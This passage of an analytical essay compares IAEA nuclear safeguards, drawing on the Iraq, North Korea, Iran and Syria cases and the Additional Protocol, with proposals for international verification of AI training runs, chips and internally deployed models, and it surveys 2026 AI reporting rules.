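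Two and a half weeks later, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's wording, which applies the monitoring to "training and deployment", so the accord seems to cover unreleased models too.

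But the findings go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to tell the government anything. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An Illinois audit covers some of the same ground, but a company will be legally required to have one.

### Who has to tell whom

Some companies must report to a government on the risks of models they use internally, but no state has to report such models to another state. Under the European rules, some information still crosses borders, because an American company that sells in Europe has to notify the European Commission. That information comes from the company rather than the US government, and a company can avoid the duty by staying out of the European market.

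A future agreement could build on these laws. If the United States had to declare American models to China, it could start from the assessments that companies already make for California, but it would have to add the military models itself.

| Regime | Trigger | Who is told | Military and intelligence systems | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing on the market, with notice possible during training | European Commission | Excluded if used exclusively for these purposes | Binding |
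| EU Code of Practice | Placing on the market, with earlier risk assessment | AI Office | Adds no duty beyond the act | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Internal use (risk summaries); release (public report) | Emergency office; public | Lawful federal activity left out; federal contracts prevail | Binding |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, plus company registration | Financial services department; public | Lawful federal activity and government developers left out | Binding from 2027 |
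| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus annual audits | Emergency agency; public | Lawful federal activity left out in the earlier text | Binding; audits from 2028 |
| China's Interim Measures | Service to the public | Internet regulator | Outside the scope unless offered to the public | Binding |
| Council of Europe convention | Being a party to the treaty | Other parties, about measures and not models | Defence excluded; national security optional | Binding on parties once in force |
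| US federal review | Planned release | Federal government | Does not cover systems with no public release | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Company's pledge | Evaluators | No duty | Promised |
| White House accord | Training and deployment | Company's board | No duty | Promised |

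## How did nuclear inspectors come to look for undeclared sites?

States have reported their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for more than fifty years, whereas they have no international duty to report AI models. For the first two decades, the IAEA mostly checked whether the reports were accurate. It began to search seriously for what states had left out only after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had developed much of a secret weapons programme at a site they had been visiting for years.

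### Checking the books

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons typically use uranium with about 90%. Raising that share is called enrichment, and most countries that do it use centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel and is extracted by a chemical process called reprocessing. Both materials are hard to make, so inspectors who know where all of a country's material is can be fairly confident that nobody is turning it into a bomb.

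The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires its members to accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards. The exceptions are the five states it recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. In 1971 the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents its member states, approved a model agreement for the other members, INFCIRC/153. Under it a state declares its nuclear material and facilities, keeps accounts and sends regular reports. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they count, weigh and sample, and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. For each accounting period they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

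$$\text{MUF} = (B + R - S) - E$$

Here B is the stock at the start, R is what came in or was produced, S is what left, and E is the physical count at the end. In an invented example, a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and then counts 549 kg, leaving 1 kg unaccounted for. Measurement error may explain the difference. The IAEA's benchmark is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which a bomb becomes possible. It sets this at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

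This works well for detecting material taken out of a state's declared stock. But a state that keeps a second, undeclared stock could still have an MUF of zero every year, because uranium that never entered the accounts changes none of the four terms.

The 1971 model gave the IAEA the right and duty to ensure that safeguards applied to *all* nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, which in principle included hidden stocks. It also allowed "special inspections" at further locations if the state's information was inadequate. But routine inspectors could go only to agreed points inside declared facilities, and the IAEA did not use special inspections to look for undeclared ones. Baute, who headed the IAEA's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that governments seemed convinced that states would keep their NPT pledges. He calls it a mistake of "the whole community" that safeguards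 included no measures to detect a state's attempts at deception.

### What the inspectors had missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT and accepted comprehensive safeguards in the 1970s. After its defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare all its weapons programmes and gave inspectors far greater powers than any treaty had. In Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, David Kay, one of the inspectors, recalls that Iraq declared on 19 April that it had no prohibited nuclear material. Eight days later it admitted to the material the IAEA already knew about and to a peaceful research programme at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad.

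The first inspection team flew out on 14 May and found Tuwaitha in ruins. Over the following months, inspectors uncovered a programme to enrich uranium in several ways. One used large electromagnets to separate the isotopes, a method the United States had largely abandoned after the Second World War. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it would probably have had a small nuclear arsenal by the mid-1990s, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998).

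Much of this work had begun close to where inspectors went. In an interview for PNNL, an American government laboratory, a participant in the later reforms recalled that every element of the weapons programme started at Tuwaitha. Baute likewise places most of the secret activities in undeclared buildings there. Inspectors checked reactor fuel in some buildings while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in others, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. The fuel accounts could therefore be correct while the enrichment work went on.

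Iraq also planned to use its declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel for one or two bombs. Ordinary accounting could have exposed this, but only once an inspector returned and found the fuel gone, and a state in a hurry might accept being discovered at that point.

The post-war inspectors could arrive unannounced and received intelligence from other governments. They also wiped surfaces with cloths and analysed the particles, which can reveal enrichment long after the equipment is gone. Even with these advantages, they needed time. An inspector told PNNL that Iraq had moved spent reactor fuel to pools on a farm outside Tuwaitha during the bombing, and that satellites missed it. The team learned the location from an Iraqi official. Iraq gave details of the crash programme only in August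 1995, after General Hussein Kamel, who had supervised its weapons programmes, fled the country and the government expected him to talk.

Baute argues that Iraq could not have done most of its secret work at Tuwaitha if inspectors had already had the powers they gained in 1997. That is plausible for Tuwaitha, where they could have asked to see neighbouring buildings. It is less clear for separate sites such as Tarmiya, where Iraq installed its electromagnetic equipment, because someone would first have had to suspect them. How quickly inspectors found things after the war is also weak evidence of what treaty inspections can do, because the victors had imposed the postwar inspections on a defeated state.

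### Old powers, tested in North Korea

The IAEA's Board first tried to make better use of its existing powers. In February 1992 it reaffirmed the right to special inspections, including at undeclared places. It also asked states to report new facilities earlier. Under the original rule, known as Code 3.1, a state normally had to send design information at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, so it could legally build an entire enrichment plant before telling the IAEA. Under the modified rule, it must report as soon as it decides to build.

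North Korea soon tested the first of these decisions. Its safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, more than six years after the country joined the NPT. In its initial declaration, it reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear centre to check this claim.

Laboratories could date the plutonium because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then begins to build up again. The time since the last separation is therefore

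$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{N_{\text{Am}}}{N_{\text{Pu-241}}}\right)$$

where the N terms are the numbers of atoms of each and λ, the decay rate, is about 0.048 per year. A ratio of 5% means that about one year has passed, and 16% means about three. The North Korean samples gave several different ages, which pointed to at least three separations. The plutonium and the waste also did not match each other, as they should have if both came from the same operation. North Korea had apparently made plutonium that it had not declared, though the samples could not show whether this was grams or kilograms.

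Waste from the earlier operations might have settled the matter. American satellite photographs showed two places at Yongbyon that looked like undeclared waste stores, and in February 1993 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both. The Board backed him after seeing the photographs. North Korea said both were military sites, refused the inspection, and on 12 March announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported the country to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but never gave the inspectors the access they had requested. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

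Inspectors could show that a declaration was incomplete and had a legal right to look elsewhere, but they still could not get in. This was partly because a special inspection amounts to an accusation. Everyone knows that the IAEA asks for one when it doubts what a state has told it, so the request itself starts a crisis. The IAEA has hardly used the power since.

South Africa, a more encouraging case, revealed in March 1993 that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT. It opened its records and sites, which gave the IAEA practice in reconstructing how much nuclear material a state had produced in total. But South Africa wanted to convince inspectors, and the IAEA couldn't design a system that assumed other states would too.

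### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform named Programme 93+2 because it was supposed to produce proposals within two years, in time for the 1995 NPT conference. The first part of the proposals used the IAEA's existing authority, for example to take environmental samples in places inspectors could already enter. The second part required new legal authority, which states would have to grant.

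States negotiated the second part in an IAEA committee in 1996 and 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) covers the negotiations. Countries with large civilian nuclear industries worried about the burden and about commercial secrets. The Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), in May 1997. Each state concludes its own protocol with the IAEA, in addition to its existing safeguards agreement. Australia signed the first one in September 1997.

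The first tool is a wider declaration. Besides its nuclear material, a state has to report:

- a description of every building on each nuclear site, whether or not it contains nuclear material;
- research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel), even if the research uses no nuclear material;
- uranium mines and plants that concentrate the ore;
- factories that make certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts, and exports of such equipment;
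- its plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years, an item also noted by the Congressional Research Service (2017), which advises the US Congress.

Most of these items leave evidence outside the declaration. An importing country may report a shipment that the exporter left out, or a satellite image may show a building that is not on the site plan. A false declaration therefore has to match more outside evidence than a false uranium account did.

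The second tool, complementary access, lets inspectors visit places beyond those where the state has declared nuclear material. The IAEA normally has to give at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there, two hours are enough, and in exceptional circumstances the notice can be shorter. The situation at Tuwaitha was almost exactly the one the two-hour rule covers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the IAEA may ask for access to check that a site contains no undeclared material or activity, or to resolve a question about whether a declaration is correct and complete.

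The protocol limits where and when inspectors can go. It bars them from checking the whole declaration "mechanistically or systematically", and if a visit is meant to resolve a question, the state usually gets a chance to explain first. The IAEA can name a location that is not in the declaration, but inspectors begin there with environmental samples and can go further only if the samples leave the question open. A state that cannot grant access to such a location must try to satisfy the IAEA at a nearby location or by other means. States can also insist on managed access, which lets them cover equipment or restrict routes to protect sensitive information, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

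Environmental sampling is the third tool. An inspector wipes a cloth over a wall, a pipe or the floor, and a laboratory searches the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Enriched particles indicate enriched material, whatever the building's official purpose. The method works because nuclear processing spreads dust that is very difficult to remove completely. The protocol also allows sampling across a wide area to find unknown facilities, but only once the Board approves the procedures, which it has not done.

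The IAEA draws on all of this to make an annual judgement about each state. If a state has only the 1971-style agreement, the IAEA can conclude at most that the state's *declared* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has a protocol, and a long evaluation finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activity, the IAEA can conclude that *all* the state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. This "broader conclusion" is still only a judgement based on inspectors finding no such signs.

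The IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating another 63 that have the necessary agreements, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). It could not draw the conclusion for Ukraine because the war prevents inspectors from verifying some declared material there. A state can therefore lose the conclusion when inspectors lose access, even if it has done nothing wrong.

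The IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force at the end of June 2025. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, which brings the number to at least 146. But joining is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline to sign. At the end of 2024, 47 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no protocol, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Brazil, for example, opposes making the protocol the standard for safeguards, Hiroshima for Peace reports.

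### Who found the hidden sites after 1997

In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, publicly revealed Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, at a press conference in Washington. Western intelligence services probably knew about it already. The group thought it was a plant for making nuclear fuel. That December, the Institute for Science and International Security, a private American research group, used commercial satellite images to identify it as a likely enrichment plant. Inspectors first visited in February 2003. Iran argued that it had not yet been required to declare Natanz, because it had never accepted the modified Code 3.1 and had not yet brought nuclear material to the site. Iran had a case on that point, but inspectors soon found other nuclear work that it should have reported.

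In Syria, Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside a building near Deir ez-Zor that showed a reactor under construction, and Israel bombed the building in September 2007. The IAEA learned of the suspected reactor only in April 2008, from the United States. Inspectors visited once, in June, and found uranium particles, but Syria had already cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Syria refused further access to the site, and the IAEA never demanded a special inspection. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

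The IAEA was able to close the case only because the Assad government fell and the new authorities gave it information and let inspectors into Deir ez-Zor and other places. In September 2026, 19 years after the bombing, the current Director General, Rafael Grossi, announced that the IAEA had resolved its questions. *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, İran'daki nükleer tesislerin durumu hakkında bilgi sahibi olmadıklarını söyledi*, a Turkish news report, quotes him as saying that the reactor had been almost finished. Reactors of that type are well suited to producing material for weapons.

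Western intelligence services also found Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom, before inspectors did. They had apparently watched it for years. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a new plant, probably because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced what they knew, and inspectors arrived in October.

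| Site or activity | Public since | Who came first | What inspectors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | 1991 | Post-war inspectors, helped by foreign intelligence | Uncovered and dismantled it |
| North Korea's extra plutonium | 1992–93 | IAEA inspectors; US satellites for the waste sites | Showed that the declaration was incomplete |
| Natanz, Iran | 2002 | Exiles in public; intelligence services probably earlier | Confirmed it in 2003 |
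| Deir ez-Zor, Syria | 2007–08 | Israeli intelligence | Found uranium in 2008; settled the case in 2026 |
| Fordow, Iran | 2009 | Western intelligence | Visited a month after Iran declared it |
| Turquzabad, Iran | 2018 | Israeli intelligence | Found uranium particles in 2019 |

Routine IAEA inspectors were the first to detect a problem only in North Korea, where they found a gap in the accounts of a known site. To find new locations, they depended on others to tell them where to look. This record may understate what the Additional Protocol achieves, since nobody can count the plants that governments decided not to build for fear of discovery. The first five cases are also not a fair test of the protocol, because Iraq's programme came before it existed, North Korea and Syria never signed one, and Iran was not applying one when Natanz and Fordow became public.

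Turquzabad is a better test of the protocol, because Iran was then applying it provisionally. In 2018 Israel publicly identified a warehouse in this district of Tehran, apparently drawing on Iranian nuclear records that its agents had stolen. Inspectors used complementary access to sample it in February 2019 and found uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. When the IAEA asked to visit two more places in January 2020, Iran refused for about seven months despite the 24-hour rule. Inspectors still found uranium particles at both. The protocol let the IAEA check what an intelligence service had claimed, although it had not located the sites.

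### Iran since 2021

Iran signed an Additional Protocol but never ratified it. It applied the protocol provisionally from December 2003 to February 2006 and again from January 2016, as part of its nuclear deal with the major powers. On 23 February 2021 it stopped applying both the protocol and the modified Code 3.1.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which Grossi sent to the Board on 4 June, describes the consequences. Since February 2021, Iran has not updated its wider declaration and inspectors have had no complementary access. Inspectors have also been unable to visit the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, so the IAEA does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. A state with spare centrifuges could install them at a site unknown to inspectors. Until June 2025, however, inspectors could visit the declared enrichment plants and check the uranium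 there.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, including those sampled in 2019 and 2020. On the same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to see it on the 13th, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). That morning Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA has never visited the Isfahan plant and doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

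The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. An agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025 set out how inspections could resume, and inspectors returned to many of the undamaged facilities. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board demanded more information about its uranium. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and all inspections stopped.

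In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed an interim accord. IAEA chief Grossi insisted that it gave inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). The IAEA has been able to visit only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September.

The most worrying gap concerns declared material. Just before the 2025 attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and would need relatively little further enrichment for use in weapons. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but it has not been able to check. It has seen regular vehicle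 traffic in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored some of this uranium, but the images do not show what the vehicles carried. Inspectors were also shut out of Iraq between 1998 and 2002. Baute found that satellite images helped him prepare inspections there but were far from sufficient to establish whether nuclear work was going on.

On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any action by the Council. AFP called the move largely symbolic in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that two months later Grossi proposed "incremental steps" to bring inspectors back. He wrote in his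 report of 13 November that the IAEA cannot conclude that Iran has kept its declared material in peaceful use. This is not evidence that Iran has diverted any, and Iran denies seeking a bomb. But the IAEA now cannot confirm that Iran's declaration is either correct or complete, whereas before 2025 it mainly doubted that the declaration was complete.

### The states that keep their weapons

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept any of these checks under the NPT. Each has instead made a "voluntary offer", under which it gives the IAEA a list of civilian facilities and the IAEA chooses a few to inspect. The state can withdraw facilities or material from the arrangement. According to JAEA (2026), Japan's atomic energy agency, the IAEA reached conclusions for 2024 about ten selected facilities across these states. It did not reach a conclusion about whether the states'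 declarations were complete.

There is some logic to this, since safeguards exist to show that a state is not making nuclear weapons, and these five openly have them. The United States made its offer in the 1960s largely to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not disadvantage only their industries. But inspections under such an offer cannot reveal a hidden military site.

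All five states also have Additional Protocols. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) records that China's came into force in 2002, France's in 2004, Russia's in 2007, the United States' in 2009 and Britain's at the end of 2020. These protocols are not equivalent to other states'. China's and Russia's are narrow and mostly concern nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

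The American protocol follows the model text much more closely, but it has a national-security exclusion. The United States can refuse to apply the protocol wherever doing so would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance, or to places and information associated with them. The US government decides for itself what qualifies, and it can also use managed access to protect such activities during a visit. Under the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, the IAEA must give the government at least 24 hours' notice, and a company expecting inspectors identifies any national security information on its premises before they arrive.

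## How far does the nuclear comparison carry over to AI models?

The comparison works fairly well for the chips and data centres that train a large model, but badly for the finished model, because anyone who has the file can copy it. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023), later the RAND paper's lead author, argues that with the right preparation, verifying rules on large-scale training would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already solved. Inspectors would need ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, and states would have to start with a limited system that could be expanded. Baker considered only training on thousands of specialised chips, since algorithms and data are harder to track. He did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team.

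### What is easier to hide, and what is harder

Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy for nuclear inspectors to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation. AI chips emit nothing so distinctive, but fewer companies make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares AI chips with the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. A secret source of new chips should therefore be harder to set up than a secret source of centrifuge parts.

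This advantage will probably shrink. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as it is now, but developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year (a hypothetical rate), a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,250 in three years. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less useful if algorithms improved a lot or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

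The comparison does not hold for copying, which makes a finished model far easier to hide than a bomb's worth of uranium. If someone takes a kilogram of uranium from a plant, the accounts should eventually show the loss, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion one-byte weights is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the whole model, and two standard AI servers contain 16. A ministry could let inspectors test the original for as long as they liked while training a copy further on another network.

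Past AI work is also easier to hide than past nuclear work. Enrichment and reprocessing leave particles that inspectors can find years later and sometimes date. A data centre uses electricity and gives off heat, but inspectors cannot tell from either which model was running, and once the operator has wiped the disks, the chips look the same whatever they were used for. Baker mentions one possible remedy, a chip that keeps a tamper-evident log of its activity, though designers would have to build this feature in.

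The size of the facilities helps the verifier, at least during training. Belfield expects that a leading training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, as much electricity as a city of a million people. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year might need around 100 kilowatts. Even the 5,000 H100s left unexplained in the earlier example draw 3.5 megawatts before cooling. Training a large model is therefore harder to hide than enriching uranium. Running a copy of the model is no harder to hide than enrichment, because two servers draw about 20 kilowatts and would fit in an office building.

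How quickly a violation becomes dangerous also depends on the stage. The IAEA inspects declared material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how fast a state could turn that material into a weapon. Baker notes that critics consider these intervals outdated, because modern technology enriches uranium much faster than was possible when the IAEA set them. For a training run, the time available is

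$$D = \frac{C}{N\,r\,u}$$

where C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, r the operations one chip can perform per day, and u the share of that speed it achieves in practice. An H100 can perform roughly $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations a day. At 40% of that speed, 30,000 of them would take about 96 days to reach California's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, so monthly inspections would give the verifier three chances to notice. Once the model works, there may be no warning at all. OpenAI put its mathematics model to work four days after the date it gives for the start of training.

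Civilian and military uses overlap in both fields. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if the operator rearranges them, but inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is. Most reactors need uranium enriched to 3–5%, so inspectors would ask a state to explain a sample at 60%. AI has no equivalent measurement, because the same weights on the same chips can both answer customers' questions and search a foreign government's software for flaws. This makes a violation easier to hide. It also gives an honest state a better reason to keep inspectors out, because a commercial data centre may be doing secret work for the army.

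### An Additional Protocol for AI

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for the most advanced AI. Belfield developed a version of this, an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA, would both spread the benefits of a technology and check that states use it safely. It would grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes, harmonise and monitor national rules, and try out data centre inspections only in its last phase.

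A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would register every advanced chip under its own number and track it from owner to owner. Countries could import such chips only if the agency had certified their rules. Within each country, companies would notify the government before large training runs, and auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. Belfield also describes how auditors could check those reports by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. The check shows auditors whether a chip is in use without revealing what it is computing.

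Belfield wants governments to be sure that no secret training runs take place, which is a form of completeness. The table arranges his ideas, Baker's and some additions along the lines of the Additional Protocol. This arrangement is only an illustration, even where its parts come from published proposals.

| Element | Nuclear counterpart | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Register of advanced chips | Accounts of nuclear material | Belfield; Baker also proposes accounting for chips |
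| Declared data centres, with usage reports | Descriptions of nuclear sites | Belfield, for reports to national authorities |
| Notice before large training runs | Early notice of new facilities | Belfield, for notice to national authorities |
| List of internally deployed models | Declaration of fuel-cycle research | Illustration, extending the IDAIS call for registration |
| Inspection of declared data centres | Routine inspections | Belfield and Baker |
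| Short-notice visits to undeclared places | Complementary access | Illustration, adapted from nuclear practice |
| Yearly conclusion on completeness | The IAEA's broader conclusion | Illustration |

The declarations should be detailed, because detail makes a dishonest state's lies easier to expose. Baker gives the example of Russia reporting its missiles. One inspection can be enough to disprove the number reported for a single base, whereas a verifier would have to know about many bases to disprove a national total. Similarly, a state that lies about how many chips it has in each building risks being caught every time inspectors choose a building to check.

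For each internally deployed model, the state might report the compute used in training, the date staff first used the model, the data centres where it runs, and a fingerprint of the weights. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It lets an inspector check whether the model on a server is the one that evaluators tested, without disclosing the weights. A model still in training would need a new fingerprint after every update, so the rule might cover only versions in use for more than a week. A state could exploit that by replacing its model every six days, so the agreement would have to treat a chain of such versions as one model.

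Short-notice visits would work better for finding chips than for finding models. Inspectors usually give a day's notice under the Additional Protocol, which is more than enough time to delete a file. If the operator has encrypted the weights, it can make them unreadable in seconds by destroying the key. Chips are harder to remove, since 5,000 H100s fill 625 standard servers of about 130 kg each, or roughly 80 tonnes of equipment. Even if an operator got them out overnight, the cooling and the power connections would remain. Inspectors could then ask why an office building needed several megawatts, but they would be much less likely to find out which model had run there.

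In its yearly conclusion, an agency might be able to say that declarations, visits and information from other governments had revealed no sign of undeclared large clusters or training runs. It could not responsibly say that a state had declared every powerful model, because all these checks would have missed a copy on two servers. The IAEA's broader conclusion covers *all* of a state's nuclear material, and there is currently no basis for an equally broad statement about model weights.

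Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres for large-scale training would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. That estimate leaves out the cost of building verification features into chips.

Timing may be harder. The Additional Protocol needed each state's consent, often including a vote in parliament, so it spread years more slowly than new techniques the IAEA could adopt by majority vote. An AI agreement could avoid this delay by including the right to visit undeclared places from the start. But Baker finds that every strong nuclear system replaced a weaker one, because states accepted intrusive inspections only after getting used to milder ones. The first draft might therefore grant the right in principle and let a majority of members choose the methods later.

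### The countries that matter most

The most serious problem with an IAEA for AI is that the IAEA was built to check states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons work closed to inspectors. The United States and China lead in AI and both expect to use it in their armed forces, so they resemble the states that the nuclear system exempts. An agency modelled closely on the IAEA might inspect a data centre in Brazil but never one that belongs to the Pentagon or the People's Liberation Army.

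The incentives also suit smaller countries better. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) help their members with peaceful uses of the technology they control, and that an AI agency could share safe applications. Belfield proposes offering access to advanced chips. But the United States already has that access, and his plan builds on American export controls, which China sees as an attempt to hold it back.

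Diplomatic tensions in November 2026 show how hard it would be to turn such controls into a common institution. The United States and nine partners signed a declaration to protect AI supply chains and stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings in this field.

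Washington and Beijing have a dialogue on AI, and in September 2026 they also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. But *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that neither includes verification or enforcement, and by mid-November the channel was not yet working. Shih and colleagues, who include Chinese and Western researchers, write that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take further research, testing and contact with the authorities and companies concerned.

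### When rivals inspected each other's missiles

The best reply to this objection comes from another branch of nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually let each other inspect their missile bases, although they never let the IAEA in.

The first US-Soviet agreements to limit nuclear weapons, in the 1970s, relied on satellites and other national technical means for verification. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 added inspections of medium-range missiles, and the START treaty of 1991 extended them to the long-range missiles that each side considered essential to its survival. The two governments told each other where their nuclear bases were and posted permanent monitors outside three missile factories. About 30 people lived near each factory and watched its fence and exits around the clock. They never went inside, but they could measure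 anything leaving the factory that was big enough to hold a banned missile, and X-ray it if necessary.

Inspectors could count warheads without learning how they were built. Under New START, the last of these treaties, the host opened the front of a missile and put a soft cover over the warheads inside, and the inspectors counted the bumps. Under an AI agreement, inspectors might similarly count the servers in a military data centre and measure its power supply without seeing any screens, or stay outside the fence and record the equipment that goes in. Either way, they could estimate the largest model the ministry could train there.

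Inspectors posted outside a data centre would still not know which models it ran. A missile has to leave the factory through a gate, while model weights can leave through a fibre-optic cable. American and Soviet inspectors also had an easier task, because their treaties limited the number of deployed weapons and neither side had to show what its warheads could do. By contrast, a behavioural red line limits what a model can do.

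The rivals also tended to leave out whatever required the most access. In 1963 they failed to agree on a complete nuclear test ban and signed a treaty that excluded underground tests, which another article in War on the Rocks describes as the category that would have needed intrusive verification. START let either side suspend nearly the whole inspection system in a crisis while it dispersed its forces to protect them. A government that believed it was about to lose an AI race would want a similar clause, and would probably use it when the other side most needed to know what it was doing.

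Baker's review found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty. That is a good record, but detecting a violation does not end it. The United States concluded that Russia had developed a missile banned by the INF Treaty, failed to get it withdrawn, and left the treaty in 2019. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the old treaty-based approach probably cannot be rebuilt in a world with three major nuclear powers. China, the third, has never taken part in mutual inspections of nuclear forces. Rivals can accept inspectors at military sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, but it took those two countries decades, and they had roughly equal forces that both could count.

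### Secret weapons work behind civilian names

The closest precedent for a dangerous model inside an ordinary-looking organisation may be the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing and possessing such weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, yet at about the time the treaty took effect it set up Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked there across dozens of sites, many of them on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons.

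The Biological Weapons Convention gave other countries few ways to investigate a suspected violation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but the only formal step available was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, fled to Britain in 1989.

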